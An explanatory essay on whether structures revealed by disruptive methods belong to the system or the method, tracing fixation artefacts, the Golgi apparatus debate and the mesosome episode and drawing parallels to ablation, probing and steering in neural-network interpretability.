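# Whether structure revealed by disruptive probing belongs to the system or to the method

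## What does it mean for a structure to be an artefact of the method?

In experimental science, an artefact is a feature of a result that comes from the method or the preparation but that researchers wrongly attribute to the undisturbed system. The risk is greatest where little is visible without interference. Biologists learned much of what they know about the inside of cells from cells they had killed, hardened, sliced and dyed. Neuroscientists worked out what brain regions do partly by studying damaged brains and partly by stimulating brains with electric current. Researchers in interpretability, which tries to explain how artificial neural networks produce their outputs, now delete parts of a network, swap its internal states between runs, or force a state on it. These are all forms of disruptive probing, which means studying a system in a way that changes its state. If a structure shows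 up only in the disturbed system, researchers need some reason to believe the undisturbed system has it too.

### Four kinds of disruption

Fixation kills cells and stabilises them, usually with chemicals, so that biologists can examine their structure. Electron microscopy requires heavy preparation because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology* explains, the microscope needs a vacuum and its beam penetrates very little. Biologists therefore have to preserve the cells and then cut them into extremely thin slices. Staining adds a substance that binds to only some components, making them stand out. In ablation, the experimenter removes or destroys a part and observes what the system can no longer do. In forced activation, the experimenter drives a part from outside, with an electrode or, in optogenetics, with light shone on neurons that carry an added light-sensitive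 protein.

Each of the four has a rough counterpart in neural networks, but the counterparts make sense only with a few basic concepts in hand.

A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The calculation runs through a series of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers, combines them according to its weights and passes on a new list. The numbers that a layer or unit produces for a given input are its activations, so they belong to a particular run rather than to the network itself.

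In the language models that most of this research concerns, the layers share a running state called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. If x is the state before a layer and f(x) is what the layer computes from it, the state afterwards is x + f(x). The final state is then the starting state plus everything the layers added. If a researcher deletes one layer's contribution, the change in output can't be attributed to that layer alone, because every later layer reads the altered stream and its contribution changes too.

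The network converts its final state into a score, or logit, for each possible next word. Researchers often measure the effect of an intervention by the logit difference, which is the score of one answer minus the score of another. It equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Suppose a model continues "The capital of France is" with a logit of 14 for "Paris" and 11 for "Rome". The difference of 3 makes "Paris" about twenty times as probable as "Rome" (e³ ≈ 20). If a deletion reduces the difference to 1, the ratio drops to about 2.7. The measure is convenient, but it ignores every other word, so a badly damaged model could put nearly all its probability on "the" and still show a difference of 3.

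The natural distribution is the set of internal states that a network reaches on ordinary inputs without interference. If two activations always rise and fall together, ordinary inputs might produce the pairs (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). An experimenter who sets the first to 2 and leaves the second at 0 has used only familiar values, but no ordinary input produces the pair (2, 0). This pair is an off-distribution state, and the later layers may respond to it through a hidden pathway, which is a computation that is inactive on ordinary inputs.

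Fixation corresponds to saving the activations from one run and studying them as a static record. Staining corresponds to training a probe, a small classifier that reads only one chosen property from the activations. Ablation has the same name in both fields, and here means removing a part of the network or replacing its output with an uninformative value, such as its average. Forced activation corresponds to steering, in which researchers add a vector to the internal state, or fix a feature at a high value, to force a concept to be active.

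The comparison is loose, especially for fixation, because a biologist cannot restore a cell after fixing it. Researchers can copy a network, rerun it exactly on the same input (apart from rounding differences on some hardware), and read every number in it without damaging it. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, uses the usual term "white box" for access to all of a model's parameters and its training set. Even with the parameters alone, researchers can compare the disturbed network in any experiment with the same network run undisturbed on the same input, a control that cell biologists have never had. Researchers disturb networks anyway because a complete record of billions of numbers is not an explanation, and changing one of them is the most direct way to find out whether it matters.

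This control over the specimen does not make the interventions natural. *To Better Twist the Lion's Tail*, Craver's short essay on optogenetics and other tools for intervention, treats precision as only one of ten virtues of such tools. Selectivity and reversibility are two others, and a further one is physiological relevance, which Craver describes as largely independent of how surgical the intervention is. Network researchers can intervene far more precisely than neuroscientists. They can set a single activation to any value and touch nothing else at that moment, which is how one arrives at the pair (2, 0).

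### Creating, distorting, destroying

A method can mislead by creating a structure. The textbook case is the mesosome, a supposed compartment of bacterial cells that turned out to come from the preparation of the samples. A method can also distort a structure that was already there. Fixed and dried tissue shrinks, for example, so a real component can appear with the wrong size or shape. In a network, a part that contributes a little can look indispensable if removing it disrupts everything downstream. The question "is it real?" suits distortion poorly, because something real is there but differs somewhat from what the picture shows.

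The remaining possibility is that the method destroys a real structure or fails to register it. This error is the hardest to notice because nothing odd appears in the record. *Data quality, experimental artifacts, and the reactivity of the psychological subject matter* (Feest, 2022) contains a possible example from psychology. In 1988 Strack and colleagues reported that people who held a pen between their teeth, which contracts the muscles used in smiling, found cartoons slightly funnier than people who held it with their lips. Seventeen laboratories later repeated the experiment and failed to find the effect, but they had told their subjects that a camera was filming them. When another group ran the experiment with and without this announcement in 2018, the effect appeared only without it. This single follow-up to a disputed finding settles little about smiling, but it shows why a null result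 under observation can be as much a product of the method as a positive one.

Biologists who study a process in a test tube, outside any living cell, deliberately purify away some features to bring out others. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science describes this approach as inherently prone to artefacts, so that researchers constantly have to relate the reduced system back to the living one.

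The stage at which the error enters also matters. An artefact of preparation arises because the experimenter changed the system before recording it, while an artefact of analysis arises later, in processing a record that may itself be accurate. The Gibbs phenomenon is a mathematical example of the second kind. Any ordinary periodic signal can be approximated by a sum of smooth waves, called a Fourier series. Where the signal jumps, say from −1 to 1, the sum overshoots. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but does not remove it. Its peak settles at about 1.18, an excess of roughly 9% of the size of the jump. The overshoot comes from approximating a jump with smooth waves, even though nothing disturbed the signal.

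Ablation and steering can produce artefacts of preparation because they change the network. A probe leaves the network unchanged, so its typical errors are artefacts of analysis. For example, it may extract a property that the network never uses. A gentler intervention helps reduce artefacts of preparation but not those of analysis. Both kinds of error can also combine, as when researchers find a direction with a faulty probe and then steer the model along it.

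### Why the verdict depends on the claim

*Experiment in Biology* treats artefacts as data that represent the underlying reality incorrectly. Being made by people does not set them apart from reliable data, despite the word's origin in the Latin *arte*, "by skill", and *factum*, "made" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), because the experimental procedure makes all data. Repeating the experiment does not separate the two either, because a procedure that creates a false structure can do so every time.

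The anthropologist Talia Dan-Cohen encountered the question of what counts as an artefact during fieldwork at a synthetic biology laboratory in Princeton. Two researchers there struggled for months to persuade reviewers that their main finding was a real result. One reviewer called it an artefact, and the researchers replied that the reviewer misunderstood what an artefact is. Dan-Cohen looked for a standard definition in the philosophy of science, found none, and set out to write one with the philosopher Carl Craver (Moore, 2022, *Distinguishing scientific results from experimental artifacts*).

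*Experimental Artefacts* (2021) defines an artefact in causal and pragmatic terms. An experiment relies on a chain of causes that runs from the thing under study to the data. An artefact involves what Craver calls a "deviant causal process", which interferes with this chain and disrupts the regular relation between what researchers observe and what they want to learn about. The definition is pragmatic because which chain counts as the right one depends on what the researcher wants to know. WashU's *One researcher's artifact is another's result* gives the example of kidney stones, which show up as sparkles in an ultrasound image. The sparkles are artefacts for an anatomist, because nothing in the kidney sparkles, but for a physician they are evidence of an object that scatters sound in a distinctive way.

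Once the researcher has fixed the question, whether something is an artefact depends on causal facts, such as whether the sparkles track stones, and not on taste. Feest reaches a similar position by treating an artefact as the conclusion of an unsound inference, drawn by researchers who mistakenly think that their data are reliable. The inference is sound only if the manipulation affected the intended variable, the measurement captured the intended variable, and nothing else interfered.

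These conditions carry over to networks with little change. Suppose researchers delete a component, see the logit difference fall, and conclude that the component computes the answer. They need to know that the deletion removed only that component's contribution, that the logit difference tracks the ability in question, and that the drop does not come from later layers receiving a state they never receive on ordinary inputs. If any of these conditions fails, the conclusion is an artefact even though the measurement is accurate.

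The same observation can support one claim about a system and mislead about another. Cutting a finger produces a clot that wasn't there before, but it also reveals the blood's real capacity to clot. Keyser (2017) argues in *Experimental effects and causal representations* that even experiments that aim to produce new effects can be informative about causes. But a response to interference can be a genuine disposition of a system and still play no part in its normal working. Suppose that adding a certain vector to a model's residual stream makes the model produce text about the sea. This shows that the model responds to the vector in this way. It would take further evidence to show that the model's activations lie along that direction when it processes an ordinary story about ships, and still more to show that the direction helps determine the next word.

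Damage to a sample can even help an experiment. In 1957 Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl tested how DNA copies itself by growing bacteria first on heavy nitrogen and then on light, and measuring the density of their DNA. They found DNA of intermediate density, as expected if each new molecule joins an old strand to a new one. They could not quite exclude the rival explanation that whole heavy and whole light molecules had stuck together end to end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the hypodermic needle they used to load the samples must have torn the DNA into small pieces, which would have ruled out the rival explanation if they had known about it. Without the tearing, the experiment would not have worked. The broken DNA was good evidence about how DNA copies itself, but anyone who used it to estimate the length of a bacterial chromosome would have reported an artefact.

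In a harder case, the data are reliable but the claim is still misguided. Feest's example comes from the history of research on perception. Some psychologists held that perception consists of simple sensations, each tied to a simple stimulus, and built experiments that isolated such sensations. Their opponents, the Gestalt psychologists, accepted that the isolation worked but doubted that it revealed the building blocks of perception, since people rarely if ever meet simple stimuli outside the laboratory. Feest calls such a conclusion a higher-order artefact, because the fault lies in the hypothesis and improving the apparatus will not remove it. The same objection can be raised against isolating a component of a network and driving it on its own.

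### Artefacts in deep learning

Buckner applied the concept to neural networks through adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a network misclassifies them. In the best-known case, a change too slight for people to notice makes a network label a picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues, who described the case, feared that such networks amount to "a Potemkin village that works well on naturally occurring data" but fails on improbable inputs. On that view, a network's competence on ordinary images is weak evidence of what it has learned.

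Ilyas and colleagues reported in 2019 that networks trained only on adversarial images classified new natural images well. They also found that removing the features behind the errors from the training data made networks harder to fool but less accurate on natural images. Features that people cannot perceive therefore carry real information about natural images. But this may not be enough to show that the features are simply part of the world and that human eyes miss them.

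Buckner argues that this conclusion is premature. Some of these features may be real patterns open only to an "alien" kind of perception, and others may be artefacts distinctive of deep learning. Lens flares and the Gibbs phenomenon show why researchers cannot use predictive success to tell the two apart. The overshoot in a Fourier series reliably marks where a signal jumps, but it gives the wrong value for the signal at that point. Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others of different design, which rules out a quirk of a single network but not a quirk of the whole family, since that would transfer just as well. Buckner thinks researchers need a systematic theory of the artefacts that deep networks produce. They have such a theory for the Gibbs phenomenon, so they know what causes the overshoot and can discount it or use it.

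In Buckner's problem, the network is the instrument and the images are the thing under study. Interpretability studies the network itself, but several of its instruments are also products of machine learning. For example, a sparse autoencoder is a model that researchers train to rewrite a network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Buckner's question then applies to whether a given feature belongs to the network or to the autoencoder, and showing that the feature predicts something about the network does not answer it.

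## Why was the Golgi apparatus suspected of being an artefact for half a century?

Cell biologists had reason to distrust their pictures before Camillo Golgi described the structure that bears his name. In the 1880s and 1890s they disagreed about the structure of protoplasm, the clear, sticky substance that fills a cell. Some saw a net, while others saw loose threads, a foam or a mass of granules. Most were looking at cells they had killed with chemicals, and they did not all use the same chemicals.

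In 1882 the biologist Walther Flemming placed threads of the alga *Spirogyra* in a 1–2% solution of osmic acid, a fixative, and found dense grey networks where the living cell has only clear sap crossed by a few thin strands. *Spirogyra* is transparent enough to examine alive, so Flemming could tell that the acid had made the networks. Liu (2016), in *Visions of Life and Matter*, a history of protoplasm research, describes how other biologists then found similar structures in things that had never been cells. Gottfried Berthold produced a fine framework by shaking a drop of egg white with distilled water. Otto Bütschli, who believed that protoplasm was a foam, made foams from stale olive oil and showed them to colleagues without saying what they were, and one colleague mistook the foam for an egg cell.

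### Granules and nets without cells

Alfred Fischer, a botanist in Leipzig, turned these comparisons into a systematic test. He was testing a claim made in 1890 by Richard Altmann, a Leipzig anatomist, that protoplasm consists of tiny granules, each an elementary unit of life. In 1894 Fischer applied five fixatives, including Altmann's own mixture, to a solution of peptone, which is partly digested protein. All five produced granules that looked just like Altmann's. Fischer could wash, dry and stain them as if they were bacteria, although the solution had contained no granules before fixation.

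He then injected peptone into elder pith, the soft tissue in the middle of an elder stem, and fixed it there. Under the microscope he saw what looked like a complete plant cell, with a nucleus in the middle and threads of granules running out to the wall. This alarmed him until he realised that the nucleus was real, left over from the living cell that had once occupied the space. Only the threads and granules came from his peptone. A test on known material can therefore mislead an experimenter who doesn't fully know what the material contains.

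By 1899 Fischer had tried up to nineteen fixatives on a range of protein solutions and catalogued the structures they produced. He hoped to identify the proteins in a real cell by matching its fixed appearance against this catalogue. But nobody could identify a substance from its fixed appearance, because substances as different as casein, haemoglobin and nucleic acid could produce identical structures, and haemoglobin could produce either granules or clots, depending on the fixative.

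In *On the Structure of Cell Protoplasm* (1899), the Cambridge physiologist William Bate Hardy offered a general explanation by treating fixation as a kind of coagulation, the process that makes egg white solid when heated. In raw egg white, protein and water are so finely mixed that the liquid looks uniform. A fixative such as mercuric chloride makes the protein insoluble. Its particles then stick together in a framework with water in the gaps, which looks like a net in a thin slice.

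Formaldehyde works somewhat differently, by cross-linking protein molecules, or forming chemical bridges between them. Hardy found that a block of gelatin containing about 13 grams of solid per 100 cubic centimetres could withstand about 400 pounds per square inch of pressure without losing fluid. After formaldehyde treatment, the block was firmer and still transparent, but Hardy could squeeze fluid out of it by hand. The fixative had rearranged the inside of the gelatin but barely changed its appearance.

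The structure also depended on the fixative and the concentration of the gelatin. With alcohol or mercuric chloride, gelatin of medium concentration became a solid full of separate bubbles about 7 micrometres across. With enough formaldehyde, the same gelatin formed an open net, as did weaker gelatin treated with alcohol or mercuric chloride. Hardy saw the fixative change the structure of real cells too. In the gut of a woodlouse, mercuric chloride produced an open net and osmic acid vapour a much finer honeycomb. He concluded that much of the structure visible in such fixed cells was an artefact, and that there was no evidence any of it had a counterpart in the living cell.

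These were early tests of a method on material whose structure the experimenters already knew, as when interpretability researchers try a tool on a network whose mechanism they planted themselves. Egg white contains no net, so if a fixative produces one there, a net in a fixed cell is poor evidence that the living cell had one.

### The water of Pavia

Golgi, a professor at the University of Pavia, announced his discovery in 1898, when this criticism was at its height. *What is the Golgi apparatus, and why are we asking?* (Munro, 2011) describes the apparatus as a set of flattened, membrane-bound compartments, usually arranged in a stack. Newly made proteins pass through it on their way to the cell surface, and it modifies the sugar chains attached to them. Nobody knew any of this in 1898. Golgi had a black network on a microscope slide, made with his own stain, which was notoriously hard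 to control.

Golgi had invented the stain, known as the black reaction, in 1873. *How Camillo Golgi became "the Golgi"* (Mazzarello, Garbarino and Calligaro, 2009) describes how he hardened blocks of nervous tissue in potassium dichromate and then soaked them in silver nitrate. The chemicals react to form silver chromate, a dark solid that fills the body of a nerve cell and all its branches. For reasons that are still unknown, this usually happens in only 1% to 5% of the nerve cells, apparently at random. This selectivity makes the stain useful, because if every cell turned black, the tissue would be an unreadable tangle.

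In 1897 Golgi noticed a network inside the bodies of nerve cells from the ganglia beside the spinal cord, clear of both the outer membrane and the nucleus. It did not always appear, and he published only after his assistant Emilio Veratti had found it in the cells of another nerve and he had obtained it reproducibly in the brain of an owl. In April 1898 he reported it to the medical society of Pavia as the "internal reticular apparatus". His students soon found it outside the nervous system too, in the adrenal gland, pancreas, thyroid and elsewhere.

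Golgi's caution was well founded. His rival, the Spanish histologist Santiago Ramón y Cajal, later recalled seeing the same structure in a rabbit's brain in 1891 or 1892, using gold instead of silver. Cajal repeatedly failed to reproduce the reaction and did not publish. Mazzarello and colleagues warn that this recollection is late and vague, but many other histologists had the same trouble. They followed Golgi's recipe, saw nothing, and joked about the miraculous "water of Pavia" that made the reaction work only there.

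The joke implied that local conditions produced the network. But a failed replication could not show whether the network was real, because most laboratories would get blank slides whether exact conditions were needed to create a false structure or to stain a real one.

In 1902 Friedrich Kopsch stained the apparatus with osmium instead of silver. Cajal, who had no reason to favour Golgi, studied it with his own methods and concluded in 1914 that it was a constant feature of all living cells. Kopsch's result ruled out an artefact peculiar to silver, but not one that could arise whenever a metal settles in dead tissue. Because the silver and osmium methods shared this weakness, their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

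Aldo Perroncito, who worked in Golgi's laboratory, had what should have been better evidence. He described the apparatus dividing in the living spermatocytes (the cells that give rise to sperm) of a freshwater snail, where fixation could not have produced what he saw. Yet Farquhar and Palade, in their centenary review *The Golgi apparatus* (1998), say the debate lasted more than fifty years partly because the apparatus could not be seen in living cells. The two accounts are compatible if the apparatus is visible in a few unusual living cells and invisible in most. In that case a sceptic could accept everything Perroncito saw and still deny that it was the same thing as the black network in an owl's brain, since no one at the time could trace the connection between them.

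Farquhar and Palade name two further reasons: the stain was hard to reproduce, and it coloured many other structures, including whole nerve cells. *Lessons from Literature of Prominent Pioneers in the Early Days* (Kondo and Hipkaeo, 2025) reports that some sceptics thought the metal settled on different things in different types of cell, which would make "the Golgi apparatus" one name for several unrelated deposits.

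The quarrel was still bitter in the early 1950s. *The Golgi War* (2018), a blog post, recounts how James Brontë Gatenby in Dublin defended the apparatus against John Baker in Oxford, each convinced that his own methods were better. Baker's obituarists later remarked that neither side seemed to have considered that the cells they were comparing did different jobs. The apparatus is far more developed in some cells than in others, so some of the variation that looked like the result of bad technique reflected real differences between cells. Golgi had already found a hint of this in the frog's stomach lining, where the apparatus lay towards the cell's secreting surface and changed shape and position during secretion.

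### Myelin figures

The best-informed attack came from George Palade and Albert Claude of the Rockefeller Institute in New York, two of the founders of modern cell biology. They proposed that the Golgi apparatus consisted of myelin figures, layered bodies that form when certain lipids (fatty substances) take up water, and that preparing the cell produced these figures. *The nature of the Golgi apparatus* (Palade and Claude, 1949) drew a parallel between myelin figures and the apparatus in ordinary body cells, and a companion paper with the same main title went further and identified the two as the same thing.

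This was a better hypothesis than general coagulation because it could explain why Golgi's network kept to one region of the cell. Protein is present throughout the cell, so one would expect coagulated protein to form a net throughout it, whereas lipid concentrated in one region could produce a lookalike there. The lipid would probably also take up osmium, which reacts readily with lipids, so Kopsch's method could not exclude this explanation. The real Golgi apparatus is a stack of membranes, which are made largely of lipid, so it is a layered lipid body too. It could therefore look the same as the artefact under a light microscope, which cannot resolve the separate layers.

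The electron microscope could resolve the layers, but at first biologists could not cut specimens thin enough for the beam to pass through. Slices had to be no more than about 0.08 micrometres thick, and the cutting machines of the time could not go below about 1 micrometre. Early electron microscopists therefore looked at the thin edges of whole cultured cells. In 1945 Keith Porter, Claude and a colleague saw dense, angular bodies in such cells and identified them as the Golgi apparatus from their size, distribution and apparent affinity for osmium. The bodies were too dense for any internal structure to be visible, so identifying them did not settle the question Claude raised four years later.

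Harder embedding plastics, glass knives and new cutting machines solved the problem of cutting thin sections by the early 1950s. In 1954 Dalton and Felix in the United States and Sjöstrand and Hanzon in Sweden described a stack of curved, smooth-surfaced sacs, surrounded by vacuoles of various sizes, in the places where Golgi's stain had marked the apparatus. The location mattered because a section alone could show that cells contain a stack of sacs, but not that Golgi had seen it. Researchers confirmed the link by locating the osmium that made the apparatus visible in the light microscope. Kondo and Hipkaeo report that it lay in the flattened sacs.

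Opinion changed quickly, although the new pictures still involved interfering with the sample. *Golgi apparatus analyzed by cryo-electron microscopy* points out that the modern picture of the organelle also depends on heavy-metal deposits in completely dehydrated samples. That picture therefore needs justification too.

Kondo and Hipkaeo list the working criteria microscopists use. A real structure should appear consistently across preparations and cell types and fit the known laws of physics, and it often has a regular pattern. Kondo and Hipkaeo even suggest, quoting Keats on truth and beauty, that beauty may ultimately be the only criterion. This seems much too lenient, since Fischer reported that he could make the nucleus in his artificial cells more beautiful by adding haemoglobin or gelatin. Regularity also does little to rule out Palade and Claude's hypothesis, because myelin figures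 are regular and layered too. The sections were persuasive because they showed much more specific detail, with the same closed sacs and surrounding vacuoles in one cell type after another.

The strongest evidence came in the 1960s, from experiments that recorded what cells did before anyone fixed them. In autoradiography, researchers give living cells a radioactive ingredient, fix them afterwards and locate the radioactivity. Charles Leblond and coworkers used this technique to show that the sugars glucose and galactose enter the Golgi apparatus. Palade combined it with the chemical analysis of broken-up cells and followed newly made proteins in the pancreas from the membranes where cells produce them, through the Golgi apparatus and into the granules that the cells secrete. A fixative might create a stack of membranes, but it could not have moved proteins through that stack while the cell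 was still alive.

Palade had thus done much to establish the function of a structure he had once dismissed. Farquhar and Palade (1981) reviewed the research since 1954 in *The Golgi apparatus (complex)*, subtitled "from artifact to center stage". Baker also changed his mind. Richard Dawkins recalled that, when he was a student at Oxford, an elderly zoologist shook the hand of a visiting American lecturer and told him, "I have been wrong these fifteen years." *The Golgi War* identifies the zoologist as Baker.

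### What the sceptics got wrong

The sceptics were right that Golgi's stain was weak evidence, but they wrongly treated that weakness as evidence that the apparatus did not exist.

Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose a microscopist thinks the apparatus is as likely to exist as not. Suppose also that the stain will show a network 90% of the time if the apparatus exists, but only 10% of the time if it doesn't. Seeing a network then raises the probability that the apparatus exists from 50% to 90%. Now suppose experiments like Fischer's show that networks form so easily that the stain would show one 80% of the time even without an apparatus. The probability after seeing a network is then 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%, which is still slightly above the original 50%. To conclude that the apparatus probably does not exist, the microscopist would need another reason, such as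 evidence that a network is *more* likely to appear when there is no apparatus.

Showing that a method can produce a lookalike removes most of the support the method gave for a structure, but more evidence is needed to show that the method created that structure. Flemming had this evidence for *Spirogyra*, because he knew what the cell looked like before the osmic acid reached it. In most cells, nobody could make the same comparison for the Golgi apparatus, because they could not see whether it was there in the living cell. The sceptics should have suspended judgement, but many denied that the structure existed.

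They also made too little of how the lookalikes differed from the original. A net in egg white has no fixed position relative to a nucleus and does not move when a gland secretes. These differences did not prove that the apparatus was real, but anyone who called it an artefact had to explain them. Fischer had seen something similar in his own work, and argued that even when a fixative creates a structure, the way it does so depends on what was in the cell, so the artefact still carries information about the original.

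Golgi's picture was incomplete. Daniel Friend later adapted the metal stain for the electron microscope and found that it marks only one side of the stack, the side where proteins enter. At the centenary, Farquhar and Palade wrote that the precise chemical reason was still unknown. The choice between "organelle" and "artefact" had left out a third possibility, that the stain showed only part of a real structure.

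### The nerve net

Golgi also used the black reaction to support the false claim that the branches of nerve cells join in a continuous net, through which impulses spread across the whole nervous system. Joseph von Gerlach had proposed a version of this theory earlier. Cajal, using the same stain, argued that each nerve cell is a separate unit that only touches its neighbours. The two men still disagreed when they shared the Nobel Prize in 1906.

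The branches that the silver stained were real, and Golgi drew them well. Mazzarello and colleagues attribute the net to overlapping and interlocking axons, the long fibres that carry signals away from nerve cells. Two fibres that cross at different depths in a slice of tissue can look joined when seen from above. The preparation was therefore sound enough, and the error came from reading connections into a flattened image.

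The stain was also badly suited to the question. If each cell had an independent 1% to 5% chance of turning black, both cells at a junction would do so in only one case in 10,000 to one in 400. At nearly every junction, at least one cell was invisible. Where two black fibres did meet, the light microscope could not separate objects less than about 200 nanometres apart.

In the black reaction, silver chromate often fills one cell to the tips of its branches and leaves the neighbouring cells clear, which is odd if they all belong to one continuous net. This evidence against the net was not decisive, because nobody knew what made the reaction stop where it did.

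Electron microscopists settled whether nerve cells are separate or continuous in the same few years in which they confirmed that the Golgi apparatus was real. Between 1953 and 1956 several groups, one of which included Palade, showed that at the junction between two nerve cells each cell has its own complete membrane. The gap between them is only about 20 millionths of a millimetre wide, roughly a tenth of the smallest gap Golgi or Cajal could have seen.

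## Why was the mesosome accepted and then rejected?

The thin sectioning that confirmed the Golgi apparatus also gave bacteriologists their first good view inside bacteria. They found the mesosome, a pocket of folded membrane attached to the cell membrane. They studied it for some twenty years and proposed many functions for it before most of them concluded that their fixatives had created it.

Chapman and Hillier (1953), in *Electron Microscopy of Ultra-Thin Sections of Bacteria I*, described dense "peripheral bodies" in dividing cells of *Bacillus cereus*, close to the new cross wall, the partition that splits the cell in two. Their pictures were too coarse to show that the bodies were made of membrane. In 1960 Philip Fitz-James described a membranous body in the middle of *Bacillus megaterium* and named it the mesosome. Woutera van Iterson called such bodies "chondrioids" because she took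 them for the bacterial equivalent of mitochondria, the compartments that supply most of the energy in animal and plant cells.

Golgi's stain had aroused suspicion because it failed so often. Bacteriologists had a much more dependable method, a recipe based on osmium tetroxide that Antoinette Ryter and Eduard Kellenberger published in 1958. *Molecular Cytology of 'Little Animals'* (Nanninga, 2023), a memoir by a microscopist from van Iterson's laboratory, calls this kind of refinement a breakthrough because it made pictures of the bacterial interior reproducible, though this meant that any error in the pictures would be reproduced too.

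### Proposed functions

Chapman and Hillier suspected that their peripheral bodies helped form the cross wall because of where the bodies were located. In *Electron Microscope Study of the Relationship Between Mesosome Loss*, Ryter and Landman (1964) looked for firmer evidence in *Bacillus subtilis* cells that had lost their walls and could not resume building walls or dividing. They examined whether the loss of mesosomes accompanied this inability. But a cell without a wall differs from a normal one in many ways, so even a perfect correlation would have been weak evidence that mesosomes build walls.

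The most ambitious proposal was that mesosomes help separate the copies of a bacterium's chromosome. In 1963 François Jacob and colleagues suggested that the chromosome is attached to the cell membrane, and that new membrane growing between two copies pushes them apart. Ryter cut *B. subtilis* cells into consecutive slices and found the DNA in contact with mesosomes. In the model that followed, the mesosome anchored the DNA to the membrane and then divided, so that each copy had its own anchor. In *Mesosomes in Escherichia coli*, Pontefract, Bergeron and Thatcher (1969) proposed that two mesosomes, one towards each end of the cell, divided the DNA of *E. coli* in a similar way. According to Nanninga, *E. coli* doesn't have mesosomes like those of *B. subtilis*, and its DNA seemed to be attached directly to the membrane.

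By the early 1970s the list of functions also included energy production, secretion, photosynthesis, nitrogen fixation and spore formation. Higgins and Daneo-Moore (1974), in *Factors Influencing the Frequency of Mesosomes Observed in Fixed and Unfixed Cells*, noted that most of these proposals were based on where mesosomes were located and how many specialised cells contained. Nobody had found an enzyme or other chemical that occurred only in mesosomes, so biochemists could not reliably tell a purified mesosome from a fragment of ordinary cell membrane. They also lacked tracer experiments like those that had shown what the Golgi apparatus does.

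The mesosome's position was also poor evidence that it was real. If a fixative makes the membrane fold, the folds may well form where something already holds or strains the membrane, such as a growing cross wall. An artifact could therefore appear regularly in places where it seemed to have a function.

### Why speed matters

Chemical fixation is slow compared with the processes inside a cell. In one of Higgins and Daneo-Moore's procedures, the cells spent 30 minutes in 0.1% osmium tetroxide and then a night in a 1% solution. The first dose quickly stopped the cells from making DNA and protein, but their own enzymes apparently went on digesting their walls. At certain concentrations, the fixatives also removed some lipid from the membranes. Membranes are fluid, so a damaged one can fold before the chemicals fix it in place.

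Signs of such damage had appeared earlier. Pate and Ordal (1967), in *The Fine Structure of Chondrococcus columnaris*, fixed one species of bacterium in two ways. After osmium tetroxide alone, the mesosomes looked like bundles of convoluted tubules, and the outermost membrane was distorted and had come well away from the rest of the cell. The mesosomes looked different when the cells were treated with glutaraldehyde, which cross-links proteins, before the osmium.

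Cryofixation replaces the chemicals with very rapid freezing. A bacterium in a thin enough layer of liquid can freeze in milliseconds, which leaves its membranes little time to rearrange. The freezing also has to be fast because water that cools slowly forms ice crystals, which can push cell structures aside and create new artefacts.

In freeze-fracture, the microscopist breaks the frozen sample in a vacuum and evaporates a metal such as platinum onto the broken surface at an angle. Raised parts collect more metal on one side and cast a "shadow" on the other. After cleaning away the cells, the microscopist looks at the metal film, called a replica, in the electron microscope. In a variant called freeze-etching, the microscopist lets some of the ice evaporate from the broken surface before applying the metal, which exposes more detail. Hans Moor and Kurt Mühlethaler, who developed the technique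 in Zürich, found that frozen yeast cells could resume growth after thawing, so a replica could show a cell that had been alive until it froze.

The replicas were hard to interpret. The technique's inventors believed that the break ran along the surface of a membrane, but Daniel Branton argued in 1966 that it splits the membrane between its two layers of lipid. Nanninga tested this by making replicas of both halves of the same broken bacterium. To find the matching halves the first time, he printed photographs of the two replicas, each covering about 10 square metres, and walked over them on the library floor. His results supported Branton's view.

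Nanninga did not initially oppose the mesosome. *Structural Features of Mesosomes (Chondrioids) of Bacillus subtilis After Freeze-Etching* (Nanninga, 1968) described its membrane in some detail. He then used freezing to check the standard preparation procedure. In *Preservation of the Ultrastructure of Bacillus subtilis by Chemical Fixation* (1969), he froze cells at three stages: after osmium tetroxide, after further treatment with uranyl acetate, and after dehydration as well. This showed at which step a change appeared, which a finished section could not show.

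*The Mesosome of Bacillus subtilis as Affected by Chemical and Physical Fixation* (Nanninga, 1971) reported few mesosomes in young cells frozen without chemicals and many in cells treated with osmium tetroxide before freezing. Nanninga suggested that mesosomes might exist in living cells but need the fixative to stabilise them, or that the fixative might disturb the membrane's metabolism and cause them to form. In print he said only that "some care is needed" in drawing conclusions from fixed cells. He later admitted that this was milder than his real opinion, and recalled that his conference talks met with disbelief and sometimes open hostility.

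### Mesosomes in 2% of cells or in 72%

In *Morphokinetic Reaction of Cells of Streptococcus faecalis (ATCC 9790) to Specific Inhibition* (1972), Michael Higgins and Lolita Daneo-Moore of Temple University reported that mesosomes grew when drugs cut protein synthesis by at least 80% while DNA synthesis continued at half its normal rate or more. Mesosomes shrank when DNA synthesis stopped. The pair argued that a structure whose size follows the cell's physiology must be real. That doesn't follow, because the amount of folding a fixative causes could also depend on the state of the cell. Fischer had made the same point about his protein precipitates in the 1890s.

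Their 1974 paper quantified Nanninga's comparison. They counted mesosomes in lengthwise breaks through the middle of *S. faecalis* cells, usually in at least 50 cells per treatment. They also tried adding glycerol, which microscopists often used to protect samples during freezing.

| Treatment before freezing | Cells showing mesosomes, no glycerol | With 20% glycerol |
|---|---|---|
| None, kept at 37 °C | 2% | 27% |
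| Poured over ice | 6% | 50% |
| Glutaraldehyde | 72% | 63% |
| Osmium tetroxide | 65% | 55% |

The osmium figures are the least reliable, because those cells seldom broke cleanly and most experiments gave only 8–14%. The glutaraldehyde figure is close to the 78% that Higgins and Daneo-Moore found in ordinary thin sections. When they froze cells straight from the culture, without first centrifuging them, only 2% showed mesosomes.

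Higgins and Daneo-Moore then tested Nanninga's second explanation. If fixatives stopped some kinds of synthesis before others, the imbalance might make mesosomes grow, as the drugs had done in 1972. But both fixatives stopped DNA, protein and lipid synthesis together and almost immediately. Higgins and Daneo-Moore concluded that fixation did not create the conditions for mesosome growth. Their experiment ruled out growth, but it did not test whether the fixative folded existing membrane.

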